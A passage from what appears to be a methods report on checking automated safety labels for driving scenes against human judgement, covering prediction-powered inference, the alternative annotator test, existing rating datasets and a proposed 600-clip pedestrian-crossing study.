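A tuned version avoids this by multiplying the program's labels by a number λ in both averages. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as human labels alone. When there are plenty of unlabelled frames, the best λ is the covariance of f and Y divided by the variance of f, and the share of human labels saved is the square of their correlation. For the Surrey labels, λ is about 0.05, so the program's labels get almost no weight. The correlation is 0.053,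 so the method saves about 0.3% of the human labels.

A better program would save many more. The next table assumes that people and the program each call about 24% of frames unsafe, as in the Surrey comparison.

| Correlation with people's labels | Frames on which they agree | Human labels needed, plain method | Human labels needed, tuned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 65% | 190% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 100% | 75% |
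| 0.7 | 89% | 60% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 96% | 20% | 19% |

The program has to agree with people on almost nine frames in ten to halve the number of human labels needed. A team can run a small pilot to estimate the correlation between the program's labels and human labels, then calculate how many human labels the main study needs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for this planning.

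The guarantee holds only if people label a random sample of the frames that the estimate covers, and the team hasn't used that sample to adjust the program. For example, if a team raised the threshold for the safety flag until the flag matched the annotator's labels, then used the same frames for the correction, the resulting interval would be too narrow.

Even if the labels mark the right share of frames as unsafe, that doesn't validate them, because false alarms and misses can cancel out, as they nearly did in the Surrey comparison. To validate the labels, a team has to estimate how often they are right about individual frames.

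A vision-language model could help with that estimate by checking the Surrey label on thousands of frames, while people check a few hundred to correct for the model's errors. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if the checker is no more accurate than the program it checks, no such correction can save more than half of the human labels. For example, if the program and the checker are each right on 90% of frames and their errors are independent, the tuned method saves 39%. If the checker is right on 98%, it saves about 81%. A team that wants large savings therefore needs a checker much more accurate than its program, and it could then use that checker to make the labels instead.

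### Can a program take an annotator's place?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose the alternative annotator test for a related decision, whether to let a language model replace human annotators. The test requires at least three people to label the same modest sample. It then leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the model matches the remaining people about as well as that person does.

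Suppose that A, B and C judge 100 clips, and the test compares how well A and the model each match B and C. They match equally well on 81 clips, A does better on 12, and the model does better on seven, so the model is five points behind. Because the model is cheaper, the test allows it to be somewhat worse, by a margin the researcher sets. With a margin of ten points, the model doesn't pass here, because with so few clips the true gap could easily be more than ten. With 400 clips in the same proportions, it would pass against A. To replace the annotators, it has to pass against at least half of them.

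This is a more realistic standard than perfect agreement, and it already accounts for the ceiling. It would also suit the Surrey program because the comparison doesn't require a language model. But the standard is only as good as the sample of people behind it. If they answered carelessly, or all looked at the scene as drivers, a program could pass with labels that were equally unreliable or that ignored pedestrians' concerns.

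### Ratings that already exist

Before recruiting anyone, a team could try its labels on judgements that others have published.

| Dataset | What people judged | Raters | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable Crowd | Which of two simulated drives is more reasonable (1,682 pairs) | 65 | Median annotator matches pooled choice 84.1% of the time |
| Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset | Three possible paths in each scene, scored from 0 to 10 (479 released scenes) | Not reported | Not reported |
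| DriveCritic | Which of two paths is better (1,166 test pairs) | 1 | Not measured |

The Reasonable Crowd is the only one of the three with a known ceiling. A team could compute the total Surrey reward for both drives in each pair and check whether the drive that more people preferred gets the higher total. The scenes only partly suit this test because they take place in sunny weather on two simple maps, without cyclists or traffic lights, and other road users don't react to the car. Comparing totals would test the whole formula, including the weights, but not the label on any single frame.

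Waymo's scenes are real and include people crossing in poor visibility, and its scoring procedure is careful. A model proposes up to 64 paths from the critical moment, a program narrows them to about a dozen, and raters choose three to score, at least one of which has to be good. But without figures on how closely raters agree, nobody outside the company can tell whether the difference between a 7 and an 8 is meaningful.

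A team that uses these data should work with the raters' original scores and not with the Rater Feedback Score that Xu and colleagues derive from them. That score grades a new path by how close it comes to the rated ones. For a rated path with score s, the new path earns

$$s \times 0.1^{\max\left\{\max\left(\Delta_{\text{lng}}/\tau_{\text{lng}},\ \Delta_{\text{lat}}/\tau_{\text{lat}}\right)-1,\ 0\right\}},$$

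where Δ is the distance between the two paths, along the road or across it, and τ is the distance allowed. The calculation takes the best result over the three rated paths at three seconds and at five seconds, averages the two, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

The allowances are large for a pedestrian crossing. For a rated path that starts at 8 m/s, they are about 3.4 metres along the road after three seconds and 6.1 metres after five. If raters gave 10 to a path that stops three metres short of a crossing, a path that stops three metres into it, among the pedestrians, could also earn 10. Even a path straight through the crossing would get at least 4, the minimum score.

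Other datasets cover narrower questions. *PSI* contains people's estimates, from the driver's viewpoint, of whether a pedestrian intends to cross, with written reasons. These estimates could be used to test the factual part of the safety flag. In *HPTP* (Rahimi and Alahi, 2024), people chose between two models' predictions of where vehicles would go in about 1,500 difficult scenes from nuScenes. They looked for varied predictions that obeyed the rules of the road, so we can learn little about safety from their choices. But each choice took 20 seconds on average, which helps in estimating the cost of a new study.

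### A study of crossing scenes

None of these datasets includes passengers' and pedestrians' answers about single moments at a crossing, so testing the Surrey safety flag properly would take new labels. A study could use 600 clips, each from a different crossing. Each clip would show the four seconds before the moment in question and then stop, so raters see how people are moving but not what happens next.

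To choose the clips, the team would run both the Surrey program and a vision-language model on a large pool of recordings. Suppose they agree on 80% of the moments and disagree on 20%. The team would draw 300 clips at random from each group. This gives it 300 disagreements to study, where a simple random sample of 600 would contain about 120. When it calculates overall agreement, it has to restore the original proportions. If people side with the Surrey program on 90% of the first group and 50% of the second, the correct figure is

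$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 82\%,$$

with a margin of about three points. Simply averaging the 600 clips would give 70%.

The study would randomly assign each rater to answer as a driver, a passenger or a pedestrian waiting to cross. All raters would say whether the car should put safety ahead of speed at that moment, and whether anyone was in the road or about to enter it. Comparing the two answers would help to show whether raters disagreed because their values differed or because one of them missed a pedestrian. Imagining yourself at the kerb is a weak substitute for standing there, so the team could recreate some scenes in a simulator and show them from the pedestrian's position.

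With five raters for each viewpoint, 600 clips require 9,000 judgements. Another 1,500 would cover two side experiments on 150 of the clips, in which some new raters see only the final frame and others also see the next three seconds. At Rahimi and Alahi's figure of 20 seconds per judgement, all 10,500 would take about 58 hours. If 105 people each judged 100 clips, each would work for a little over half an hour. The team should recruit new drivers, experienced drivers and people who don't drive, and spread them evenly across the clips and viewpoints. It should also have annotators comment on each choice, as Helou and colleagues advise, though this would take more time.

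To find the ceiling, the team would compare each rater with the other four who judged the same clip from the same viewpoint, then compare the program with those four. The team would weight the clips as before, so that the raters and the program are judged on the same mix of easy and difficult scenes.

The team should publish its pass mark before it collects any labels. It could require the lower end of the 95% interval for the program's agreement to be no more than five points below the human average. With a margin of error of about three points, the program would have to score no more than about two points below that average to pass. It should have to pass for each viewpoint separately, because otherwise a high score with passengers could offset a low one with pedestrians.

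A second pass mark should cover the clips that every rater calls unsafe, because an average can hide serious errors like the random forest's choice to hit the pedestrian. The team might require 95% confidence that the program misses fewer than 5% of such clips, which takes 59 clips if it misses none and 93 if it misses one. The first 600 clips might not contain that many, in which case the team would have to look for more. If the program fails and the team changes it, it will need a fresh set of clips for the next test, because the old ones will have influenced the changes.
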